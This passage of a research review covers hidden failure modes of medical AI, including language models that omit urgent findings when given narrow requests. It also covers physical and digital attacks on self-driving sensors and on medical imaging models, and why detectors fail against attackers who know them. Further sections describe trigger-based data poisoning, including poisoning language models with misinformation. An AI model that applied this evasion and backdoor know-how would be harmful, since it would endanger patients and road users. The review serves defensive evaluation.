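Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic method that grouped X-rays by how similar the model's internal data for them was. Among the collapsed lungs, 17% had drains in the group with many errors, compared with 84% in the group with few errors, so the method correctly linked the errors to the absence of drains. It did not separate the relevant subgroups in a collection of bone X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that such methods can fail because training encourages a network to ignore details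 that seem irrelevant to its task, so the detail that explains the errors may be missing from the network's internal data. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes a way to find subgroups when the records that would define them are incomplete.

A model's average performance can hide worse performance in a subgroup, even one that appears in hospital records. In Dutta and colleagues' silent test, Epic's model had an area under the curve of 0.89 using the definition of sepsis they had trained it on. But 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the area was only 0.75. The model was much better at separating very sick people from fairly healthy ones than at finding sepsis among people ill enough to be admitted.

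### Dangerous findings that nobody asked about

A model may also recognise a dangerous condition but not report it because the request was about something else. Shin (2026) tested this in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* with 64 written radiology scenarios. Each described a lung nodule and a more urgent finding, such as a tension pneumothorax, a collapsed lung in which trapped air puts pressure on the heart. Four general-purpose language models received each scenario with different instructions.

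When Shin asked for all clinically significant findings, the models reported the second finding almost every time. When Shin instead asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported the second finding in 53% of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%, GPT-4o mini in 9% and GPT-4o in 8%. Shin calls this drop the inattentional gap, and it ranged from 0.47 to 0.92.

The open request is the control condition. It shows that the same model could report the same finding from the same text, so a lack of medical knowledge doesn't explain the omission. Shin also tested a stricter instruction to report only the nodule, and none of the models mentioned the second finding. That result is less surprising, since the instruction excluded other findings. The request for a work-up had no such restriction, and a radiologist who noticed a tension pneumothorax while measuring a nodule would be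 expected to mention it.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The two AI models that judged the answers read only the first 1,500 characters of each, so they could have missed a warning near the end of a long work-up. When Shin repeated the test and had the judges read the full answers, the two OpenAI models reported the second finding in 19% to 20% of scenarios, about twice as often as before, which still leaves a gap of around 0.8. The 64 scenarios were also synthetic, combining eight nodule descriptions with eight urgent findings, so they provide less evidence than 64 real and varied cases would.

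An experiment with images found a similar effect. When asked to describe everything in a chest image, GPT-4o reported a yellow star pasted onto it 96% of the time, but it never mentioned the star when asked to count ribs. A star is easy to add and score, but it isn't a disease. Shin's small pilot with real findings on X-rays didn't produce reliable numbers.

The effect was weaker in 36 written driving scenarios. When asked for the status of the vehicle ahead, the models still mentioned a second hazard 58% to 97% of the time. According to Shin, the effect was weaker because the driving hazards, such as a child entering the road, were so obvious. The test used language models reading descriptions, so it provides little evidence about the perception software in a car.

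Shin then tried three more powerful models on 24 of the radiology scenarios. Claude Opus 4.8 was largely unaffected, reporting the second finding at least 83% of the time under the narrower instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it at most 9% of the time. GPT-5 never reported it, although only nine of its answers to the work-up request could be compared with its open answers. Newer models have come out since, and the differences between these three suggest that a hospital should test the exact model it plans to use.

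In a small test, GPT-4o mini wrote the nodule reports and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each one against the original description for critical omissions. GPT-4o mini left out the second finding in all 24 scenarios, and Claude caught every omission. In 24 similar scenarios with no second dangerous finding, Claude raised three false alarms. It did not invent an emergency in any of them. It disputed the follow-up recommended for the nodule in one and objected to missing routine statements in the other two.

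Because the test used only 24 scenarios of each kind, the reviewer's true miss rate could be as high as about 12%, and its false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. If one scan in 100 contained a second dangerous finding, a reviewer with the measured error rates would raise about 124 false alarms and 10 correct ones per 1,000 scans. Whether the reviewer is worth using depends largely on how quickly a radiologist can dismiss the false alarms.

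## Can a vehicle tell when its sensors are being deceived?

A vehicle can detect some deceptions, especially those its developers anticipated. Telling an attack from an ordinary sensor fault is harder, and researchers have seldom tested detectors against attackers who know how the detectors work. Many attacks that fool one component don't change how the car drives.

### The main deceptions and how detectors look for them

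| Deception | What the car perceives | Check that may expose it | Innocent cause of the same signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False laser returns | A phantom obstacle | Compare lidar with cameras and radar | The camera can't see in the dark |
| Erased laser returns | An empty road where there is an obstacle | Follow objects over time | A lorry blocks the view |
| Disrupted camera | A blurred or striped image | Compare overlapping cameras | Dirt, glare or vibration |
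| Altered sign | No sign, or the wrong one | Compare with a map | Roadworks have changed the signs |
| False position signals | The wrong location | Compare with inertial sensors | Satellite signals bounce off tall buildings |

Comparing sensors works when an attack on one leaves the others untouched. Other checks use time and physics. A real lorry doesn't appear from nowhere 15 metres ahead, and it blocks laser beams, so the lidar should register an empty "shadow" behind it. Inertial sensors measure the car's acceleration and rotation, so it can estimate its own movement without relying on its surroundings. Developers can also train a classifier to distinguish normal data from attacked data using examples of both.

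Six of the nine defences in the 2022 review by Shen and colleagues used consistency checks, and the other three tried to make the model harder to fool. Only three of the eight papers describing these defences tested them against an adaptive attacker.

### Phantom and missing vehicles in lidar data

Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested nine lidar detectors on simulated attacks. They took 195 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each from a public Waymo dataset and made 12 altered versions of the set, with more than 460,000 lidar scans in total, each stored as a set of points in space (a point cloud). In six versions they inserted a phantom vehicle, using laser returns recorded from a real one. In the other six they erased 90% to 100% of the returns in a sector around a real vehicle. Each attack lasted up to 3.2 seconds and was followed by an equally long pause. A 20-second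 drive has room for about three attacks, so despite the many scans, each version contains fewer than 600 separate attacks.

A phantom attack succeeded if the model drew a box that overlapped the phantom by at least 70%. An erasure attack succeeded if no box overlapped the real vehicle by that much. The models detected 7% to 54% of phantoms and missed 50% to 100% of erased vehicles, depending on the model and the version. The table covers the densest phantoms at a fixed place on the road, and erasure across a 60° sector, where the simulated attack removed only 90% of the returns.

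| Model | Scans combined | Score on clean data | Phantoms accepted | Real vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 46% | 53% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 34% | 73% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 59% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33% | 74% |
| LoGoNet (also uses cameras) | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 68% |
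| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |

When the attack removed every return from a narrower, 20° sector, each model lost at least 94% of the vehicles.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models with better scores on clean data resist erasure better but accept more phantoms. Judging by the table, the number of scans a model combines seems to matter more than its clean score. All four models that combine several scans accepted 45% to 54% of phantoms, while all five single-scan models accepted 32% to 37%. DSVT nearly matches the best models on clean data but performs like the other single-scan models under attack. With four scans instead of one, CenterPoint scored only 3.4 points higher on clean data but accepted many more phantoms and lost far fewer real vehicles.

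These models relied mostly on the latest scan, although earlier scans ought to help them detect that a vehicle has suddenly appeared. With a 40° erasure, the four-scan CenterPoint lost about 47% of vehicles when only the newest scan was altered and about 90% when all four were. It lost only about 15% when the newest scan was clean again but the other three were still corrupted.

Zhang and colleagues blame the phantom problem partly on a common training method. Developers cut recorded vehicles out of one scene and paste them into others to give the model more examples. The pasted vehicles may break physical rules, for instance by failing to block what is behind them, and the model learns to accept them anyway. A phantom attack adds fake vehicles in much the same way. This explanation is plausible, but the main experiments don't test it by retraining a model without pasted vehicles and checking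 whether it accepts fewer phantoms. If developers trained all nine models this way, the method alone also can't explain why the multi-scan models did worse.

They tried one mitigation, a memory module that predicts which parts of the scene should be occupied and compares this prediction with each new scan. They added it to PHiM, trained on a twentieth of the data. Averaged over the six versions of each attack, the module reduced the share of vehicles lost by about 2 percentage points but increased the share of phantoms accepted by about 2.4 points. The reduction is too small to make the model safe.

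The 70% overlap rule may also make these figures understate the danger from phantoms and overstate the danger from erasures. It counts a phantom with a badly placed box as rejected, though a car might well brake for it, and a real vehicle with a badly placed box as lost, though the car might well avoid it. The attacks were simulated, and nobody has checked the ranking of the models against real spoofing equipment.

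### When sensors disagree

LoGoNet used cameras as well as lidar, but it wrongly detected more phantom objects than three of the four other single-scan models did. Combining two sensors to find objects is different from using one to check the other, which requires a rule for what to do when their readings conflict.

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 2% of real obstacles, independently. If the car brakes only when both report an obstacle, it misses about 4% of them, and an attacker can hide an obstacle by fooling either sensor. If one report is enough, the car misses only 0.04%, but an attacker can stop it by making either sensor detect an obstacle that isn't there. The sensors disagree about nearly 4% of real obstacles even when nobody is attacking, so a detector that treated every disagreement as an attack would be wrong almost every time.

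*Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla et al., 2025) shows how an attacker can exploit this ambiguity with ordinary mirrors. A mirror can redirect the sensor's laser beam, which either hides an object or makes one appear in the wrong place. In outdoor tests, a mirror removed a traffic cone from the lidar data, and the car's software marked the spot as free space. Larger mirror arrays produced a phantom object that the detector labelled as a car with up to 74% confidence. When the software was driving the car at 8 km/h (5 mph), it stopped for the phantom in every successful attack.

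If an attacker uses a mirror to make the lidar report a car that isn't there, the camera would show no car in that spot. But the same mismatch occurs when a camera fails to see a real car in the dark, and ignoring the lidar would then be dangerous. Braking is the cautious response, but it is also what the attacker wants. Checks on the laser signal may not help. Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses so that they can reject pulses sent by an attacker, but a mirror reflects the car's own pulses.

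Yahia and colleagues also tried a thermal camera. The mirror stood out as a cool rectangle on a warm road, and the phantom had no heat of its own. This is evidence for one explanation over the other, which a simple mismatch doesn't provide. However, the contrast can disappear in hot weather, and thermal cameras have low resolution and add to the cost. The team also proposes identifying mirrors from the strength and shape of the returning pulses, but hasn't built such a system. *MirrorGuard* (2026) is a more recent defence designed for mirror attacks.

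Their evidence is stronger for phantom objects than for hidden ones. They showed that the cone vanished from the car's map, but they didn't let the software drive the car towards it, so the tests don't establish whether the car would have hit it.

*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) tested malware hidden inside a lidar on a military-style autonomous vehicle running unmodified production software. Corrupting the lidar data alone made the vehicle swerve around obstacles that weren't there, even though its cameras were working properly. Cutting off the data caused an emergency stop that looked just like an ordinary fault, so an operator who saw only the stop would probably call for repairs.

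### Checking position against inertial motion

A self-driving car must locate itself to within a fraction of a metre. Satellite positioning helps, but the signals are faint when they reach the ground, and a nearby transmitter can drown them out or imitate them. Many self-driving systems therefore also estimate their movement by matching each lidar scan to the previous one, but false laser returns can corrupt the estimate.

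*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on this matching and a defence. Earlier attacks worked mainly in open places with few features. In simulations of a feature-rich campus, the new attack shifted the estimated position by at least 3 metres in 87% of trials, compared with 23% for an older method. Indoors, with a real lidar on a small test rig, it succeeded almost every time.

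The defence compares the movement estimated from lidar with the movement estimated from inertial sensors and wheel rotation:

*Disagreement = w₁ × direction error + w₂ × speed error*

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the software discards the lidar estimate and switches to dead reckoning, which adds up the car's movements from its last trusted position. When the attack ends, the software restarts the lidar matching and joins the new track to the old one. On two simulated test routes, 96% of the software's alarms were correct, and it detected 97% of the errors caused by spoofing. Switching to dead reckoning also prevented the sudden large position errors that occurred without the defence.

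The 96% figure would be much lower in ordinary driving, where attacks are rare. Nagata and colleagues also say choosing the weights is difficult when the route isn't known in advance. They haven't tested the defence on a real vehicle.

A slower attack might stay below the alarm threshold. By one estimate, an error of 0.29 metres can take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road. If the threshold allowed a disagreement of 0.1 metres per second, an attacker could produce that error in about three seconds without triggering an alarm. Dead reckoning, the fallback, has a similar limit. If it misjudged the car's direction by half a degree, the car would be 0.29 metres off course after 33 metres, or 2.5 seconds at 30 mph. Dead reckoning can therefore cover a short interruption, but the car soon needs another way to find its lane.

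### Intrusions on the vehicle's internal network

A separate type of detector monitors the messages between the car's computers. Most cars send these messages over a network called the CAN bus. Each message carries a label for its content but, in the basic design, no proof of who sent it, so an intruder who reaches the network can imitate the brake controller. In 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the internet in this way, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

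Intrusions are easier to detect on a vehicle's internal network than on an office network because the traffic is more regular. If a controller sends its speed reading every 10 milliseconds, a detector expects 100 such messages a second, and an intruder who adds false readings raises the count. An intruder who stops the real controller from sending and takes its place can keep the count right, so some detectors also look for small differences in timing or voltage that identify the sending device. Others look for values that contradict each other, such as a speed of zero while the wheels are turning.

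None of this helps against a mirror at the roadside. The lidar still sends its usual messages on schedule, and they accurately record what it measured. Digital signatures on the messages wouldn't help either, because they show where a message came from, not whether the sensor was deceived.

### Disrupted cameras and a detector with a perfect score

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two end-to-end driving agents that use cameras and lidar, Transfuser and Interfuser, in closed loop in the CARLA simulator. The three attacks affected only the cameras. The first simulated the blur that sound can cause by disturbing the inertial sensors in an image stabiliser. The second imitated electromagnetic interference, which leaves coloured strips across the image. The third altered pixels slightly to create ghost objects.

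The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. With every image blurred, Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. Attacking about two images a second was sometimes enough to cause a collision or a red-light violation.

Stronger interference didn't always do more harm. These are Transfuser's scores:

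| Interference | Every image | Every 4th image | Every 11th image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 13 | 60 |
| Medium | 70 | 100 | 22 |
| High | 0.3 | 100 | 22 |

Interfuser scored 100 under some interference settings. Without an attack, it drove so slowly that it ran out of time, and it scored lower. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on whether the strips happen to cover something important. Chance probably matters too. All the driving took place on one 1,130-metre route, and many scores are exactly what a single drive with one or two infractions would produce, so each figure seems to come from one drive. The worst results are convincing evidence that the agents can fail badly, but the differences between neighbouring settings mean little.

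Their attack detector, also called AD², looks for inconsistencies between three overlapping cameras and between successive images. It classified all 4,450 test cases correctly, including 1,780 without an attack. It is small and takes 0.16 milliseconds per case on a graphics processor.

The perfect score comes from a narrow test. The detector learned from examples of the same three attacks in the same simulator, though on a different route. When Sahu and colleagues tried a general method for recognising unusual images, it could partly separate the blurred images from normal ones but not the other attacked images, so a new kind of attack might go unnoticed. The detector raised no false alarms on 1,780 unattacked images, but that result is still compatible with about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 images a second. The simulated attackers also didn't know about the detector. Sahu and colleagues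 argue that designing sound or radio interference to get past it would require great precision, which may be true but needs testing. They haven't connected the detector to a fallback, so the experiment doesn't show that detecting the attacks would have prevented any of the collisions.

Some defences try to clean the image instead of raising an alarm. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked recorded video that OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, used to estimate the distance to the car in front. For cars within 20 metres, the strongest attack caused an average error of 34 metres. Randomly resizing and padding the images cut this to 5 metres. But for cars 60 to 80 metres away, where simple random noise caused an error of 0.14 metres, the same defence increased the error to 24 metres. This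 harm to nearly normal images matters because a car that can't detect attacks would have to use the defence all the time.

### Why fooling a detector may not affect the driving

Most studies stop once the attack has fooled a component. Shen and colleagues found that only 25.4% of the evaluations they reviewed tested the effect on the whole driving system. For attacks on camera object detection, the most studied target, the figure was 7.4%. By comparison, all the attack studies in a similar review of drone security tested the whole system. More recently, *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) filtered 9,748 search results by venue and relevance down to 21 papers.

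An attack with a high success rate against one component may have little effect on the whole system. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack could fool a camera detector in 98% of images and still fail to disrupt tracking. Conversely, a standard accuracy score can barely change even when an attack often succeeds. In ATLAS, MSF-8f accepted 54% of the densest roadside phantoms, but its score fell only from 74.4 to 74.1, because one extra vehicle hardly affects an average over thousands of objects. Detection accuracy is only loosely connected to driving safety, so a tester has to measure how much an attack reduces each.

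The best evidence about vehicles on sale comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 that display stop signs, speed limits or both to the driver. They used three published methods to make altered signs that were meant to go unrecognised, and tried 30 combinations of car, sign and attack three times each. The attack worked every time in two combinations and never in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar research models.

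One possible reason is that three of the four cars remembered a sign once they had seen it, even if it then disappeared for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might recognise it. To plant a fake one, it has to work only once. If there are n such moments and the attack succeeds at each with an independent probability p, then:

*Chance of hiding a sign = pⁿ*

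*Chance of planting a fake sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Over ten moments, an attack that works 90% of the time at each moment hides a real sign throughout in only 35% of attempts, while one that works 10% of the time makes a fake sign appear at least once in 65%. Averaging over images would therefore greatly overstate the success of the hiding attack and greatly understate that of the fake-sign attack.

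But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car that didn't remember signs resisted every attack, and the only car that was fooled did remember them. There were also few attempts, and three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%. All the tests took place at 5 mph on sunny afternoons. They covered only hidden signs, so the low success rate can't be assumed to hold for fake ones, which Wang and colleagues' analysis suggests are easier to attack with.

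Later stages of the driving software can block an attack or make it worse. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested attacks on cars that share sensor data with each other. In one simulated case, a phantom car cut in and made the victim car brake to 18 km/h. In another, the phantom fooled the detection and prediction software, but the planning software ignored it because it stayed far enough ahead. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) warns that the controllers meant to prevent a collision when other software fails can also have weaknesses, which measuring detection accuracy can't reveal.

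Closed-loop tests also need a good baseline. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked driving models that explain their decisions in words, and one of them often left the road even when it wasn't under attack. If a model already drives badly, an attack may appear harmless or even helpful.

### Are these attacks a realistic danger?

Sceptics can point to the 28 failed combinations and to *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review which found that errors such as a misread sign or a late detection lead to braking or a collision only in carefully designed scenarios. The result may depend on the vehicles' relative speeds or on another car changing lanes at the right moment. Someone who wants to cause a crash also has simpler options, such as stealing a stop sign. In 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, which requires no knowledge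 of machine learning.

The cone protests also show that some people want to interfere with these cars. The mirrors in the 2025 study cost about $60, and an attacker can choose a suitable junction and wait. A method that works on one car may work on every car in a fleet with the same sensors and software, whereas stealing a sign affects only one junction. The lack of known attacks is only weak evidence that none has happened, because an emergency stop caused by an attack can look like a fault.

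The sceptics are more convincing about deliberate collisions than about unwanted stops. Researchers have used mirrors to stop a real car, though it was travelling at 5 mph and running open-source software. None of the tests described here made a commercial robotaxi hit something at normal road speed. Unwanted stops are still worth preventing, since a stationary car can block an ambulance or be hit from behind.

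If attacks are as rare as the sceptics believe, nearly all of an attack detector's alarms will be false. An emergency stop would then be a poor fallback, because the car would often stop needlessly and an attacker could easily force it to stop. Slowing down while the car gathers more evidence would usually be better, provided the remaining sensors can still detect a pedestrian.

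## Can tampering with medical AI be detected?

Some tampering with medical AI can be detected. The most dependable checks establish where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Detectors that look for traces of tampering in the image do well against attacks chosen by their developers, but often fail against attackers who know how the detectors work. An attacker can interfere in four places, and tampering in each place leaves different evidence.

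| Place | What the attacker changes | Evidence left behind | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored scan | The picture, for example by removing a tumour | A signature that no longer matches, archive logs | Archive administrators, or a radiologist if the work is crude |
| Model's input | Pixel values, by amounts too small to see | A difference between the archived scan and what the model received | An attack detector, or a radiologist who disagrees with the model |
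| Training data | Images or labels the model learns from | Records of who supplied them, misses concentrated in one group | The developer, or researchers who study patients' outcomes |
| Text given to a language model | A hidden instruction or a false clinical note | The text, if someone kept a copy of the full input | Anyone who reads that copy |

### Stored scans and digital signatures

An intruder who alters a scan in the archive can deceive the radiologist as well as the model, because both use the same image. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, recommend digital signatures to detect such changes. The scanner calculates a short code from the file's contents and encrypts it with a private key that only the scanner holds. Any workstation can decrypt the code with a matching public key and compare it with a new code calculated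 from the file. If anyone has changed the file, the two codes will differ. An intruder who took over an administrator's session, as the IntelePACS flaw allowed, could alter the scan but couldn't sign it again without the scanner's key.

The DICOM image format already has a field for signatures, and some scanners can create them. But a signature is useful only if the workstation or the model's server checks it before using the scan. It also can't show that a scan was genuine before the scanner signed it. Many scans come from outside the hospital, sometimes on unprotected discs, and the hospital can't use signatures to check files that were never signed.

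### Detectors for altered inputs

If the attacker wants to fool only the model, much smaller changes are enough. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, trained models to recognise cancer in chest CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans. They then changed each image by at most 0.004 per pixel, about one grey level in 256 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell from 75.4% to 25.6% for CT, from 76.4% to 23.9% for mammograms and from 92.4% to 7.65% for MRI.

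They trained five detectors to tell altered images from genuine ones. About half the test images were altered, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Detector | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| DenseNet | 99.7% | 99.9% | 80.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.1% | 75.6% | 93.9% |
| Support vector machine | 92.6% | 74.4% | 83.9% |
| Random forest | 90.6% | 67.1% | 86.9% |

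ResNet and DenseNet are neural networks that examine the whole image, while the other three detectors are simpler methods that use features a DenseNet extracts. No detector was best on all three kinds of scan. Smaller alterations were harder to detect, but they also reduced the cancer model's accuracy less.

The detectors learned from images altered by one method, and the table shows their results against a similar method. Both methods make many small changes, up to the same limit, that push the model towards a wrong answer. Against a simpler method that makes a single change, ResNet's accuracy on MRI scans was only 73.3%. In all these tests, the attacker knew everything about the cancer model but did not account for the detector.

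### What happens when the attacker knows the defence

Levy and colleagues rebuilt five published defences for medical imaging and designed an attack tailored to each. Two of the defences include a detector, and the other three are meant to make the model harder to fool. The table shows the defended system's accuracy in reading or classifying images.

| Defence | Images | No attack | Original attack | Informed attack |
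|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of unusual activity in the model | Chest X-rays | 95.2% | 90.4% | 4% |
| Average of several models | Lung CT | 84.7% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Built-in noise removal | Chest X-rays | 85.5% | 43.2% | 3% |
| Extra layers in the network | Chest X-rays | 84.6% | 50% | 22.9% |
| Training on altered images, plus a detector | Chest X-rays | 79.5% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
| Training on altered images, plus a detector | Retinal scans | 99% | 52.1% | 14.1% |

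The first detector had an area under the ROC curve of 0.97 against the original attack and 0 against the informed one. An area of 0 means the detector gave the altered X-rays lower suspicion scores than the genuine ones. Joel and colleagues still cited this detector as effective a year later.

The results for the fourth defence are less informative because Levy and colleagues couldn't obtain the original code and used a different network. Their version did worse under the original attack than the same model with no defence. They also gave most of their attackers complete knowledge of the system. A real intruder might lack that knowledge, but a hospital can't rely on this because an attacker may be able to buy the same product and study it. The noise-removal defence failed even against an attack that used only similar models the team had trained.

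A detector tested on fixed attacks gets an inflated score because those attacks were not designed to evade it. The tester searches for image changes that make the cancer model give a wrong answer, without requiring that the changed image also pass the detector, so the changes often leave a recognisable trace. The detector learns to recognise this trace, and the tester then measures it on more images made the same way. An informed attacker searches for changes that fool the model and that the detector does not flag. An image has tens of thousands of pixels, and many combinations of changes will fool the model, so there is a good chance that some leave no trace the detector can recognise.

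*Score on fixed attacks = average sensitivity over the attacks the tester chose*

*Sensitivity to an informed attacker = lowest sensitivity over every attack that still fools the model*

A detector's sensitivity to the hardest attack to detect can't be higher than its average sensitivity, and it may be far lower. Suppose a detector catches 99% of successful alterations. An attacker with a private copy of it could keep trying variations, and if the attempts were independent, 300 of them would give a 95% chance that at least one went undetected. Even a test with an informed attacker gives only an upper limit on the detector's lowest sensitivity, because someone else may design a better attack.

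Levy and colleagues urged researchers to attack their own defences, and some now do. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a detector on one type of attack on ordinary photographs and found that it still did well against four others. It also tested the detector against attackers who knew about it. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) argues that tests in medicine should include realistic changes made by image-generating AI, not just pixel noise. Training a model on such images made it considerably more robust.

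Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) repeat the mistake of not testing a detector against attacks designed to evade it. Their method, described in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, adds a little random noise to each scan and raises an alarm if the model's answer changes a lot. They report up to 99.8% success, and on average the method caught 94.8% of altered images and raised false alarms on 3.0% of genuine ones. But they stopped each attack as soon as the model's answer changed, when the image was still close to the borderline and a little noise could easily change the answer back. An attacker could alter the image further. They say it is impossible to create an attack adapted to their method, but they didn't try, and Levy and colleagues cite earlier research on making alterations survive interference.

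They also discarded failed attacks and images the model had already misread. That is reasonable if the aim is to catch only harmful alterations, but it raises the score. For one chest X-ray model, the detector caught 99.1% of the selected images and 86.1% of the full set.

Even a detector with the average error rates would be hard to use in a hospital. If one scan in 10,000 had been altered, it would raise about 95 correct alarms and 30,000 false ones per million scans. Checking a digital signature avoids this problem, and knowing how signatures work doesn't help an attacker.

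### Chest X-ray tests that disagree

The choice of images and models also affects how vulnerable a diagnostic system appears. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, by Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, reviews 16 earlier studies of attacks on chest X-ray models. Every study used a single dataset, and nine tested only one type of network. Nine used models that gave only a yes-or-no answer, although X-rays often show several diseases at once. Only five considered an attacker without full access to the model, and only two tested strong defences.

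Ghamizi and colleagues then ran a larger evaluation with three datasets, seven models and 18 diseases, sampling 5,120 X-rays from each dataset. Their main measure compares the diseases that the model ranks highest after an attack with the correct ones. These are the shares of X-rays on which the top-ranked disease was still correct:

| Model trained on | NIH X-rays | CheXpert X-rays | PadChest X-rays |
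|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.8% | 34.4% | 3.3% |
| CheXpert | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| PadChest | 8.3% | 11.8% | 12.1% |
| All three | 4.8% | 5.6% | 8.6% |

The NIH model was the most robust of these four on NIH images but ranked third on PadChest images, so the ranking depends on which images a study uses. It also depends on the measure. When Ghamizi and colleagues compared the top three diseases instead of the top one, the NIH model did worse on its own images (21.4%) than the PadChest model (34.9%).

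They also argue that some wrong answers are more dangerous than others. Confusing two diseases that need the same treatment, for example, may do little harm. They therefore designed an attack that pushes the model towards diseases that rarely occur together with its original top answer. Under this attack, the NIH model's top answer was correct on about 3% of X-rays, down from 13.8%. Standard measures of error didn't track this kind of risk well. But how rarely two diseases occur together is only a rough guide to the harm from confusing them, so a hospital would also need doctors' judgement.

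The scores may still be too favourable. In one test, the model looked slightly more robust when the attacker was allowed larger pixel changes. This shouldn't happen, because a stronger attacker can do everything a weaker one can. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest that their attack hadn't searched long enough. The evaluation gives good reason to distrust a detector score from one model and one collection of scans, although it doesn't test detectors.

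### Poisoned training data

Checking each new scan doesn't help if the model learned from corrupted images. In their January 2026 review of data poisoning, Abtahi and colleagues combined findings from 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 corrupted samples can be enough to compromise a model, with attacks typically succeeding at least 60% of the time. For image-reading networks, the reported success rates were 70% to 95%, with training sets of 10,000 to a million images. Most of these experiments used standard research datasets, many of them not medical.

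In these studies, an attack usually counts as a success if the model misbehaves when an input contains a trigger, such as a particular visual pattern. The model works normally on other inputs, so a hospital's acceptance test would probably miss the tampering. Abtahi and colleagues say that success depends on the number of corrupted samples rather than their share of the training set, so adding clean data gives little protection. A plausible reason is that the trigger appears only in the corrupted images, so training on clean ones doesn't correct the model's response to it. Abtahi and colleagues instead point to repetition, since the model sees each sample several times during training and 250 samples give 750 to 1,250 exposures. This is less convincing because the model sees each clean sample just as often.

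The hypothetical lung model misses cancers in certain demographic groups. If belonging to a group is the trigger, every correctly labelled cancer from that group counteracts the poisoned images. An attacker might then need many more than 250 poisoned images, unless the training set contained few cancers from that group.

Language models may be vulnerable to even smaller proportions of false data. NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, reports that when its researchers replaced 0.001% of a training set with medical misinformation, the resulting model was significantly more likely to give harmful answers. Training sets like this are so large that 0.001% can still be a lot of text.

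The estimates of how long an attack would go unnoticed, including the 6 to 12 months for a radiology model, are much less certain than the laboratory results. They are expert judgements about eight hypothetical attacks. The shortest is 3 to 6 months, for a poisoned scheduling system, and the longest is 3 to 5 years, for a poisoned system that allocates donor organs. Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence as medium for five of the scenarios and low for three.

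Abtahi and colleagues propose detecting poisoning by running several different models on the same cases. If the newest version of a radiology model starts to disagree with older versions or other companies' models, mostly about patients from one group, a person investigates. This could work if the poison affected only one of the models, but it would fail if they had all been trained on the same corrupted data, for example because several companies had built on the same general-purpose model. Radiologists already disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. If the models disagreed as often, a hospital with 100,000 scans a year would have 3,000 to 5,000 disagreements even without an attack, and a few dozen missed cancers would be hard to spot among them. Abtahi and colleagues say that the method is unvalidated and that its costs and false alarm rates are unknown.

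Abtahi and colleagues also describe a conflict between detection and privacy law. In one of their scenarios, people pose as patients and give scripted medical histories, which later become training data. No single record looks suspicious, so someone would have to compare many patients' records to find the pattern. US and European privacy laws restrict such comparisons, and a hospital may not have the evidence to justify one until after it has made it.

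The conflict is real, but both sets of laws allow some use of records for running health services or for security. Abtahi and colleagues call the difficulties operational hurdles, not insurmountable legal barriers. Hospitals often avoid large comparisons because they fear breaking the rules, though the review doesn't measure how much delay this causes. Some checks also need no new comparison of identifiable records. For example, each new version of a model can be tested on a fixed, anonymised set of confirmed cancers from every group.

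### Hidden instructions to language models

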